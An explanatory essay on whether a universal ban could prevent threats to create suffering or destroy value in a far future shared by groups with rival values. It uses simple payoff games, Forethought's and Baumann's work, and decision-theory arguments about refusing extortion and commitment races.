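# Banning threats to create suffering or destroy value in a future shared by rival values

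## What a threat is, and why rival values make threats possible

A threat is a conditional commitment to do something bad for another party, made to change what that party does. Kidnappers, governments and business rivals all make threats, and game theorists have studied them since at least the 1950s. A smaller, more recent literature covers threats in the far future, when groups with very different values might coexist and each control large resources. Any of these groups could try to extract concessions from another by threatening to create something the other finds terrible, such as large-scale suffering. One possible remedy is a universal ban, under which every party renounces such threats. Two alternatives to a ban are for well-designed agents to refuse to give in, or to arrange for threats to fall on something harmless.

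Nobody appears to have drafted such a ban in full, and little has been written about threats of this kind. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, says people hesitate to publish on the topic because learning about it can sometimes make threats more likely. The essay mentions the idea of a ban only briefly, and says it is not obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be acceptable to all sides, or stable.

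### Neighbours with different values

In Forethought's optimistic picture of a shared future, most people want a pleasant and recognisably human world, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the chance of some such division as one of the main reasons for not treating the future as simply won or lost.

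The division does not settle everything, because many groups also care about what happens outside their own territory. A person who thinks animal suffering is bad usually thinks it is bad on both sides of a border. A preference about what happens in territory that others control is a nosy preference, and economists have known for decades that such preferences cause trouble. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recalls Amartya Sen's argument that individual rights, such as the right to read a book others disapprove of, can clash with the principle that an outcome everybody prefers is better. In the example, as described in Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Lewd's first choice is that Prude has to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. Prude's first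 choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd enjoys it. If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather that Prude did.

Lewd's reading upsets Prude, but it is not a threat, because Lewd reads for his own pleasure. In Forethought's example of a threat, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice has no wish to mistreat animals for its own sake, but she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he does not value at all. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

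The threat in this example depends on both Bob's concern for animals and Alice's indifference to them. Without Bob's nosy preference, Alice could threaten him only with an attack on what he owns. If Alice cared about animals too, carrying out the threat would be bad for her. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the second point, listing overlap between people's values among the factors that may discourage extortion.

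Alice could also threaten to withhold something Bob would like, or destroy something he treasures. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* treats these cases as less worrying because a threatener can generally exert more pressure, for the same sacrifice, by threatening a specific harm. The main concern is therefore disvalue, which is what is bad in itself according to a value system, rather than the mere absence of something good.

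### A game with three outcomes

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatened act as one that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in performing. In its example, Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he retreats from the local market. Bob may retreat, but if he refuses and she goes ahead, she has wasted her money only to make things worse for him.

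A made-up game with round numbers shows the parts more clearly. One party, the threatener, demands an asset that is worth 10 to either side. The other party, the target, can hand it over or refuse. Carrying out the threat costs the threatener 1 and the target 100. With the threatener's result written first, the outcomes are:

- No threat: (0, 0)
- Concession, where the target gives up the asset: (+10, −10)
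- Execution, where the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat: (−1, −100)

A threatener who meets a refusal and then does nothing ends up back at (0, 0).

These payoffs satisfy the conditions for extortion in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Concession is the best outcome for the threatener but leaves the target worse off than the default, which is what would have happened without the threat. Execution leaves both worse off than the default. The harm to the target distinguishes extortion from haggling. A buyer who walks away leaves the seller at the default, whereas a target who refuses here may end up 100 below it and would much rather the threatener could not make credible threats. The test works only if the parties agree on the default, and they often do not, which is a problem for any rule against threats.

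### Why a threat needs commitment

The game is easiest to solve from the end. Suppose the target has refused. The threatener can give up 1 to inflict a loss of 100, or it can do nothing. Neither choice will get it the asset, so a threatener that cares only about its own interests does nothing. The target expects this and refuses, so a threatener that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat.

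Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same result in a formal model: a threat cannot extract money if the threatener cannot commit to it and would be worse off carrying it out. If the threatener would benefit from the harmful act and the game has no fixed end, the victim may make repeated payments, and the prospect of the next one keeps the threatener from acting. This does not apply to Alice, who gains nothing by mistreating animals. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, described the general difficulty as a built-in implausibility, since the threatener has to make the threat believable even though carrying it out would usually be irrational or leave the threatener worse off.

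A threatener can solve this problem by committing, which means binding its own future conduct in a way that others can see and believe. It then no longer has a choice at the last step. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat burdens its maker if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds. A threatener confident of success can therefore commit to enormous harm and expect to lose nothing.

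Reliable commitment may become much easier. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", which could help groups that do not trust each other to trade. Presumably the same technology could also commit a threatener to carrying out a threat. But Baumann notes that commitment may be hard to demonstrate when the threatener could act only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over.

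A target may yield even if it is not certain that the threat will be carried out. Let *p* be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. The target then loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 10 for certain by yielding. A target that considers only the present case therefore yields whenever *p* is greater than 10 percent.

The threatener has a break-even point too. If it is fully committed, it gains 10 whenever the target yields and loses 1 whenever the target refuses. If the target yields with probability *q*, the threatener gains on average when 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which is true when *q* is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

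A target that considers future cases will calculate differently, because giving in can encourage others to make threats too. As Baumann points out, satisfying a demand for $10,000 may therefore cost much more than $10,000. If yielding once brings a second demand of the same size, and the target meets that too, its loss in the game rises to 20 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leads to a standing policy of refusing threats.

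### When extortion is attractive

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* reduces the payoffs to three ratios. In its example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and would cost her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it.

| Ratio | What it compares | Favours the threat if | Alice's button | The 10/1/100 game |
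| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r*₁ | threatener's gain from a concession, divided by its loss from execution | above 1 | 2 | 10 |
| *r*₂ | target's loss from conceding, divided by its further loss if execution happens instead | below 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| *t* | harm of execution to the target, divided by its cost to the threatener | above 1 | 20 | 100 |

Baumann offers the cut-offs as rules of thumb and expects extortion to work well only if all three conditions hold. The second ratio is equivalent to the target's 10 percent threshold, since *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂) is 0.1.

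The third ratio, *t*, is less well founded than the other two. Each of those compares two amounts on one party's own scale, whereas *t* compares one party's losses with another's, and utility has no natural common unit. Dollars supply a unit in Baumann's example, as does the asset worth 10 to either side in the game. But when the asset is worth the same to both parties, *t* equals *r*₁(1 + *r*₂)/*r*₂, so it must exceed 1 whenever *r*₁ does. This is consistent with Baumann's own example of a failing *t*, in which the button also destroys all of Alice's money, lowering *t* to 1 but also *r*₁ to 0.1. So *t* seems to be an independent condition only where the two sides value the asset differently.

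The ratios are probably more useful for seeing what would discourage threats. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so *r*₁ falls from 2 to 0.4 and the threat looks like a bad bet. Bob would lose $11,000, so the counterthreat makes things worse for both of them if it fails to deter her. Criminal law lowers the same ratio by giving extortionists more to lose, and Baumann thinks it works reasonably well, given how risk-averse most people are. A ban backed by penalties would work the same way.

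He also separates disapproval of a particular harm from disapproval of extortion in general. The distinction matters to those with unusual values. If Bob's neighbours do not care about animals, they will not object to what Alice threatens to do, and they would side with him only if they disliked threats in general.

### How threats come to be carried out

Carrying out a threat is worse for both parties than if no threat had been made or the target had conceded. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome to which all the parties prefer some other one, and discusses the old puzzle of why intelligent, rational actors would ever reach such an outcome. In the game, full knowledge would prevent it, because a target that knows the threatener has already committed will yield if it considers only the present case, and a threatener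 that knows the target will refuse has no reason to commit.

A threat can fail simply because one side misjudges the other's resolve. The target may mistake a real commitment for a bluff, or the threatener may expect a stubborn target to give in. Even careful parties can make these mistakes, because each knows things about itself that the others do not, and often gains by misrepresenting them. Powell (2006), writing about war between states, describes the resulting trade-off between risk and return. The more a state offers, the more likely the other side is to accept and war to be avoided, but the less the state keeps for itself.

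A threatener faces a similar trade-off. Suppose that one target in five has bound itself to refuse, the rest will yield, and the threatener cannot tell which is which. Its average gain from a committed threat is 7.8, so it goes ahead, knowing that it will have to carry out a fifth of its threats. The threatener loses so little by carrying out a threat that it would break even only if ten threats in eleven failed, while the target loses 100 each time.

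DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give reason to be cautious about assuming that far more capable agents, able to inspect each other's workings, would avoid all this. Earlier work had shown how mutually transparent computer agents can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two self-interested players both do worse than if they had cooperated. But it assumed complete information and neglected the losses that private information causes. They think greater transparency might help with these losses too, and their own framework lets agents disclose private information conditionally.

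Transparency also leaves open which side gets to commit. Baumann imagines two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but Baumann finds it equally plausible that the threatener commits verifiably and the target, foreseeing this, gives in. He sees no obvious solution. The dangerous case is when each side commits before seeing what the other has done. The target must then refuse and the threatener must punish, which gives the payoffs (−1, −100).

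Threats might also be carried out when there are more than two parties or more than one round. Several threateners might make demands of the same target, which cannot satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would work very well, because refusing becomes more attractive as giving in requires larger concessions. A threatener might also carry out one threat to make its later ones more believable, though he expects that in most settings a reputation for extortion hurts the threatener more than it helps.

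### Resources surrendered and harm carried out

A future full of threats could go badly for Bob even if nobody ever carried one out. Each concession moves 10 from one side to the other, so the payoffs sum to zero, but it is a loss by Bob's values because the asset now goes to uses he cares nothing about. Enough such losses would leave him with little to pursue his values with. Forethought also raises the concern that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is carried out.

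When a threat is executed, by contrast, the asset does not change hands, and the two parties together lose 101 units of value. The notes to *Convergence and Compromise* illustrate the possible scale of the loss by supposing that executed threats take up 1 percent of all resources and are as bad as such threats can be. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the resources diverted from good uses and one for the harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the harm outweighs everything achieved with the other 99 percent, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing. The factor of 100 is an illustration, and people disagree widely about the right weight. Someone who puts it near 1 has more to fear from extortion than from a small number of executed threats, while someone who puts it very high has more to fear from the executed threats.

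A target can also suffer either loss without the other. If it always yields, it avoids the harm but may be stripped of what it owns. If it always refuses, it keeps its assets but risks having the threat carried out. A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent both losses. But a threatener that usually gets its way would give up gains of 10 under the ban to avoid an occasional loss of 1.

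## The case for forbidding threats to everyone

Forethought's concern with threats comes from its hopes for trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, and they doubt that most people will ever agree on which futures those are. They therefore think the most likely route to a very good future is for a minority to end up with the right values and bargain with everyone else.

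The gains from such bargains could be large. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Each side would then get more than if they had split the resources and lived separately. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future at 5 to 10 percent of the best possible, provided humanity survives. He thinks partial agreement and trade raise it comfortably above 1 percent. But his estimate leaves out the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls "a big caveat", and executed threats are one possible cause of such suffering.

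Threats and trade both need parties that want different things, can bargain easily and can bind themselves to what they say, so better tools for bargaining would make both easier. After a trade, both sides can agree that the contracts behind it made the world no worse, but the target of a threat will usually wish that the other side had never been able to make it. The purpose of a ban is to prevent threats while preserving trade.

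### What 1 percent of resources could do

Forethought's illustration, in which executed threats take up 1 percent of all resources, is easy to generalise. Let *f* be the share of resources that goes into executed threats. Let *w* be the weight of bads against goods, so that a unit of resources spent on the threatened harm is *w* times as bad as a unit spent on the best goods is good. If all other resources go to the best goods, the value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is

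(1 − *f*) − *wf* = 1 − (1 + *w*)*f*

With *f* at 1 percent, weights of 1 and 100 give Forethought's two results.

| Weight of bads (*w*) | Value of the future if *f* is 1 percent | Share *f* that would cancel all the good | Most that complete prevention is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 2% of resources |
| 10 | 89% | 9.1% | 11% of resources |
| 100 | −1% | 0.99% | all resources |

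Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if doing so takes substantial resources. The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of resources worth using. A ban that uses a share *c* of all resources and stops every executed threat leaves a future worth 1 − *c*, so it is worth having as long as *c* is less than (1 + *w*)*f*. A ban that stops only half of them is worth half as much.

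Nobody has estimated *f*, and the 1 percent is only an example. Forethought gives reasons to think that *w* could be well above 1. Some moral views give more weight to suffering than to happiness, and some bads might take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. The game with payoffs of 10, 1 and 100 already implies a weight of 100, because the threatener gives up 1 to inflict a loss of 100, measured against an asset that both sides value equally. On the other hand, the illustration treats every executed threat as being as bad as a threat can be, and many would presumably be less bad.

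The formula also optimistically assumes that the other 99 percent of resources goes to what the view in question values most. If the goods came to only 10 percent of the best possible value, the highest figure in MacAskill's range, threats carried out with 1 percent of resources and a weight of 10 would cancel them.

### Which value systems have most to lose

A single weight is too simple for many value systems, and Forethought sorts them by two further features. The first is whether value has a ceiling. On an unbounded view, twice as many flourishing galaxies might be twice as good, while on a bounded view value approaches a maximum and extra galaxies eventually add almost nothing. The second is how goods and bads combine. A view that sums them jointly subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the ceiling to the balance, so surplus goods can make up for some bads. A view that sums them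 separately applies the ceiling to the goods alone, and goods beyond the ceiling make up for nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the future contains 10,000 units of resources, of which 100 go into executed threats and 9,900 into goods. A bounded view reaches its maximum value, +1, at 10 units of good. If it also has a minimum, it reaches that value, −1, at 10 units of harm. Harm counts as much as good except where the table gives it a weight of 100.

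| Value system | Result with these numbers | Forethought on the chance of a mostly-great future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded, summed jointly | balance of 9,800, so value is +1 | likely |
| Bounded, summed jointly, bads weigh 100 times as much | balance of −100, so value is negative | unlikely |
| Bounded above and below, summed separately | +1 − 1 = 0 | unlikely, and at most net zero |
| Bounded above only, summed separately | +1 − 10 = −9 | unlikely, and probably net negative |
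| Unbounded | at most 9,800 out of 10,000 | uncertain |
| Unbounded, bads weigh 100 times as much | at most −100 | unlikely |

A mostly-great future here means one that captures most of the value achievable on the view in question. On views that sum goods and harms separately, a small amount of harm can prevent such a future. With these numbers, 10 units of harm, or a thousandth of all resources, would cancel everything good in the future, even though a unit of harm weighs no more than a unit of good. If such a view sets no lower limit on value, a larger future is worse, because the goods have already reached their ceiling while 1 percent of a larger total produces more harm.

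Preventing threats would improve the future more on some of these views than on others. Forethought thinks that without value-destroying threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on all of them except the linear views, on which value rises in proportion to resources. Groups with linear views usually want all the resources for their own purposes and have less to gain from compromise. A ban would spare them harm but would not bring them close to their best future. Since nobody knows which view is correct, Forethought gives weight to the fact that most of them are sensitive to executed threats.

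### Creating harm and withholding good

Threats to create harm probably exert more pressure than threats to withhold or destroy something good because they can threaten a larger loss. If Alice withholds a benefit she would not otherwise have provided, Bob stays at the default and loses only a gain he hoped for. If she destroys something he treasures, he can lose at most what he has. If she creates something he finds terrible, his loss depends on how much she spends and on *w*, and it can far exceed the value of everything he owns.

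The size of the difference depends on Bob's values. If *w* is 1, a unit of created harm is no worse for him than the loss of a unit of good. If he holds a bounded view and is already close to his ceiling, withholding more good makes almost no difference to him, but harm may still count in full. Destruction can also take little effort, since a library that took centuries to collect can burn down in an afternoon. The asymmetry is therefore a tendency, and Forethought claims only that creating harm generally seems more effective.

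Forethought notes that people today typically have far fewer legal remedies against a threat to refrain from doing a great deal of good than against a threat to do harm. A ban that covered only creating harm and destroying value would leave Alice free to walk away from a bargain, as she is now.

### Losing everything without a single executed threat

The formula counts only executed threats, so it leaves out the successful ones. Suppose Bob owns 100 units and hands over 10 every time someone threatens him. After ten threats he has nothing left, and *f* is still zero. How much he minds again depends on his values. If 10 units are enough to satisfy him, he loses little from the first nine threats, but if he values units linearly, each threat takes away a tenth of what he could have achieved.

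Bob could protect himself with threats of his own, as he does with the second button in Baumann's example, but not if his principles forbid him to threaten anyone. Forethought's worry about people with the correct moral view applies to any scrupulous group, whether or not its morality is correct. It implies that resources will tend to move to the least scrupulous groups.

The best reason for a rule that applies to everybody seems to be that Bob no longer needs threats as a deterrent if Alice renounces them too. If he renounces them alone, he gives up his deterrent while Alice keeps her threat. Bob could also refuse to give in to Alice's threat, which requires no threat of his own, and the better refusal works, the less he needs a ban.

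Another argument is based on what restrains extortion now. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann suggests that the most important factor is plausibly that extortion is simply illegal. This is one line in a list of open questions, and he gives no evidence for it. His work on extortion also mentions other restraints, such as reputation and overlapping values. If he is right, though, most people are safe from extortion because an authority has power over both the threatener and the target, and groups in distant parts of the universe may have no such authority in common.

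Baumann himself asks how punishment could stay effective in radically different circumstances, and whether such broad measures are tractable. He thinks surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats away from what their owner really cares about, may be more tractable.

### Four things a ban could forbid

A ban could forbid making threats, carrying them out, yielding to them, or building agents that can commit to them. Forethought does not say which of these its imagined legal system would forbid. These options would have quite different effects, which the 10/1/100 game can help compare.

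If everyone obeyed a ban on making threats, the game would stay at (0, 0). Violations are also easier to detect because a threat cannot work unless its target knows about it, so there is always at least one witness. But the target may prefer to give up 10 quietly if reporting the threat means risking a loss of 100. The ban also needs a definition that separates threats from hard bargaining. And once someone has made a threat, the ban gives them no further reason not to carry it out.

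A ban on carrying out threats applies at that point, and it might also discourage people from making threats in the first place. If the ban brings the probability that a threat is carried out below the target's 10 percent threshold for giving in, the threatener has no leverage. But if a weaker ban reduces the probability only to 20 percent, the target still gives in. The threatener then never has to carry out the threat, so extortion could be widespread without anyone breaking the law.

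Lawmakers could avoid having to judge motives by forbidding the harmful act itself, for example by outlawing the mistreatment of animals everywhere. Alice could then no longer legally carry out her threat. But this would extend Bob's values to territory that others control, and many groups would presumably object even if they didn't intend to threaten him.

Another possibility is to forbid targets from giving in to threats. Baumann asks whether society could make it harder to transfer resources under extortion, perhaps by checking for extortion before allowing a transfer. If every target wanted to give in, the checks would have to stop more than ten in eleven transfers for a committed threatener to lose on average. That may be feasible for money or territory, but it would be harder when the target concedes by doing nothing, such as by dropping an objection to someone else's plans.

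A ban on yielding could solve a collective problem. When one target refuses, threats become less profitable and all potential targets benefit, but the one that refused bears the loss of 100 alone. Each target would therefore prefer to yield while the others refuse. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes the same difficulty with goods that many people value for moral reasons, such as poverty relief, where everyone would rather let others pay. Governments have historically dealt with it by compelling people to contribute. With threats, the compelled contribution could be terrible, because if the threatener has already committed, the law forbids the target from yielding to prevent a harm that is otherwise certain.

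The remaining option is to forbid building agents that can commit to threats. MacAskill expects that some groups could modify or bind themselves to produce what others regard as bad unless they receive resources. If these groups could not commit in this way, their targets could ignore their threats. The ban would not stop a party that would gain from the harmful act anyway.

A ban on every kind of binding commitment would also block useful ones, such as the iron-clad contracts that Forethought hopes will support moral trade, or a target's commitment to refuse threats. Exempting these would require distinguishing threats from useful commitments, which brings back the problem of defining a threat.

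Limiting how long commitments last would not help much either. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them after a set period, such as 20 years, because advanced AI could make commitments bind indefinitely. But a threat may need only a week to succeed, so a 20-year limit would not stop it. And if the ban had the same limit, a threatener could wait for it to expire.

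Lawmakers can combine these rules, as the United Nations Charter does by forbidding states both to threaten and to use military force. But any authority that could enforce them throughout a shared future could also enforce other rules. Forethought warns that a majority might ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to how most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs. A minority might therefore escape extortion but be forbidden to use its resources for what it wanted, and this risk is a drawback of prevention.

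### Doubts and later proposals

Forethought's authors write that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". Their argument supports preventing threats, by whatever means, more than it supports a ban. They doubt whether a legal system against threats would be acceptable and stable, so they see threats as a danger even where there is law. They also suspect that drawing the line objectively is very difficult, since existing laws against extortion and blackmail leave room for value-destroying threats. MacAskill says that prevention "might be quite hard".

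A group that can coordinate to fund a shared good may also be easier to threaten, according to Forethought's 2026 work, which does not draft a ban. In the main example of *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values copies of himself a thousand times as much as a good that everyone shares. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as he could fund alone, and is a thousand times better off. But their coordination could also make it easier to threaten them with something they all dislike. The paper suggests that the members would still come out ahead by their own standards. People who care mainly about avoiding bad outcomes might not, because they would face the added risk and get less of the benefit.

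Others have looked for remedies that require threateners to give up less. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni sees it as an advantage that these changes can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power. A ban on threats does shift bargaining power, because it deprives successful threateners of their gains.

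*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a future in which large parts of the reachable universe have agreed to "basic constitutional ground rules" for peaceful relations. The illustration does not list the rules, but a ban on threats would be a natural candidate. However, the paper's federation demands less of its members at each broader level, while a ban on threats would have to be strict at the broadest level, because a single group outside the ban could threaten every group inside it.

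## The view that well-designed agents need no ban

A target can decide on its own never to give in to threats, so a rule that covers everybody seems unnecessary. If potential threateners know that a target never gives in, threatening it is a waste of effort, with or without a ban. Some writers on decision theory argue that a well-designed agent would refuse by default, even without a reputation to protect or a contract that binds it. If they are right, advanced agents would not threaten one another, and a ban would add little.

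### Choosing a policy

The argument starts from a dispute over how a rational agent should choose. Under causal decision theory, the agent asks which act would cause the best outcome. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that it should instead ask which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The difference matters when someone has predicted the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a new answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other still gives the old one. In the same way, an agent that imagines choosing differently should also imagine that the predictor expected it to.

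*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, even when a different action now looks better. Under both theories, an agent should consider how its way of responding to threats affects which threats it receives.

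The main example of extortion in *Functional Decision Theory* is mechanical blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

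A victim who follows causal decision theory receives the blackmail letter and reasons that the program is already running. The choice is now between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so the victim pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this.

A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, because refusing is the better policy. If the victim's policy is to pay, the blackmailer will have foreseen that and started the program, and the victim loses $1,000. If the policy is to refuse, the blackmailer will have foreseen that too and not started the program, so no letter comes and the victim loses nothing.

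This still works if the blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes and sends the letter to somebody who will refuse. The average losses are then:

| Victim's policy | Perfect predictor | Wrong 0.09% of the time | Wrong 0.11% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $900 | $1,100 |

The functional agent refuses at an error rate of 0.09 percent and pays above 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as an example of a rate at which it pays, but this looks like a mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average.

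At 0.09 percent, the agent refuses to pay even when it has the letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged it. It loses a million dollars that it could have saved by paying a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this conclusion is odd, but reply that an agent willing to make an exception here would be a more tempting victim and would lose more overall.

The same comparison works in the 10/1/100 game. A target that always yields loses 10 per threat. If a target that always refuses still receives a fraction *e* of those threats, it loses an average of 100*e* for each threat the yielding target receives, so refusing is better if *e* is below 10 percent. The blackmail victim could tolerate only 0.1 percent because the harm was 1,000 times the demand instead of 10 times. In general, the tolerable fraction is the demand divided by the harm. If the harm were a million times worse than the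 concession, refusal would be worthwhile only if it deterred all but one threat in a million. This condition is hard to meet, and the threats that worry people most about the far future are those whose harm far exceeds the concession.

### Whether refusal needs a new decision theory

Most academic decision theorists have not taken up functional decision theory, although Levinstein and Soares published their version in *The Journal of Philosophy*. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), contrasts academics with the rationality community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI, where many people take the theory very seriously. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces the disagreement to the standard of rationality used by Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. One can agree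 that agents who refuse end up richer and still think that refusing is irrational once the letter has arrived.

This dispute has limited bearing on the question of a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that causal decision theorists would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that such commitments are consistent with causal decision theory, because making one in advance causes others to behave better. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* likewise reads the new theories as theories of commitment, which answer a different question from the one academics are asking.

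On either theory, being willing to refuse protects a target only if the threatener can tell that the target would refuse before deciding whether to threaten it. A target that would refuse on principle gets no protection if it looks just like one that would give in.

It is also unclear whether advanced agents will refuse to give in to threats unless someone designs them to. DiGiovanni sees no clear selection pressure towards theories like functional decision theory. He cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) on a common type of machine learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings. Under certain assumptions, such a system can settle only on behaviour that matches causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in which the two theories disagree. Agents could still be committed to refusing, but the result suggests that designers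 would have to build in that commitment.

### How rarely a target must yield

A target can deter threats without refusing every one. In the 10/1/100 game, a threatener breaks even if the target gives in to one threat in eleven, so a target that gives in less often is not worth threatening, provided that threateners know its policy and care about their average result.

If somebody threatens the target anyway, giving in occasionally reduces its expected loss only slightly. At the threshold, the target gives in and loses 10 in one case out of eleven, and refuses and loses 100 in the other ten. Its expected loss is 1,010/11, or about 92, compared with 10 if it always gave in and 100 if it always refused.

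Yudkowsky has proposed a form of this policy for bargaining in general, and it works much better in the usual examples. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. It can accept an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer a fair split. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the responder accepts it with a probability just under 5/9. The proposer never gains by offering less than $5, but most low offers are still accepted. If the responder rejected every offer below $5, it would get nothing whenever the two players had slightly different ideas of fairness.

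Chicken is closer to a threat. Two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, they get 2 each on average. If one driver insists on going straight, the other can swerve about 97 percent of the time. The insistent driver then gets 1.85 on average (5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03), which is less than the coin toss would have given.

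It may seem strange that the same reasoning recommends yielding 97 percent of the time in Chicken and less than 10 percent of the time in the 10/1/100 game. The reason is that a crash is terrible for the insistent driver too, so even a small risk of one is enough to deter it. A threatener that loses only 1 by carrying out its threat needs far more discouragement. The following table keeps the concession at 10 and the harm to the target at 100, and varies only the threatener's cost:

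| Cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat | Yielding probability at which threats stop paying | Target's expected loss if threatened anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 92 |
| 10 | 50% | 55 |
| 100 | 91% | 18 |

Probabilistic yielding therefore works well against threats that would hurt both sides badly, but poorly against threats that would do the threatener little harm to carry out, such as Alice's threat to mistreat animals she does not care about.

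The target also needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose, but groups with very different values may know little about each other's payoffs. Supporters of the policy advise a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright. Refusing protects the target from exploitation but gives up the advantage that yielding sometimes was meant to bring.

### The threatener's reason to commit

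So far the threatener has looked at the target's policy before deciding what to do. The mechanical blackmail case assumes that the blackmailer runs her program only if she predicts payment. If she ran it regardless, her error rate with people who refuse would be 100 percent, and by the theory's own calculation the victim should pay. The theory's success in this case therefore depends partly on the kind of blackmailer the victim faces.

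A threatener has the same reason to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore threats. In the 10/1/100 game, each side can either adapt to what the other has settled on or commit regardless. With the threatener's result first, the outcomes are:

| | Threatener adapts | Threatener commits regardless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Target adapts** | depends on who settles first | (+10, −10) |
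| **Target refuses regardless** | (0, 0) | (−1, −100) |

Each side does well if it is the only one to commit, but neither gains anything from its policy if both do.

This can happen without either side being foolish. A threatener that commits without looking gains on average if more than one target in eleven will yield. A target that always refuses loses 100 whenever it meets such a threatener. But if all other threateners leave known refusers alone and exploit everybody else, refusing beats yielding as long as fewer than one threatener in ten commits without looking. So a threatener that expects a fifth of targets to yield is right to commit, and a target that expects a twentieth of threateners to commit without looking is right to refuse. Both can be right about the population and still end up at (−1, −100) when they meet.

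Kokotajlo describes the wider problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Whichever of them commits first can control the other, so each wants to commit as early as possible, before it has had time to think. An agent counts as committing first if it does so before learning what the other has done, even if the other committed earlier by the clock.

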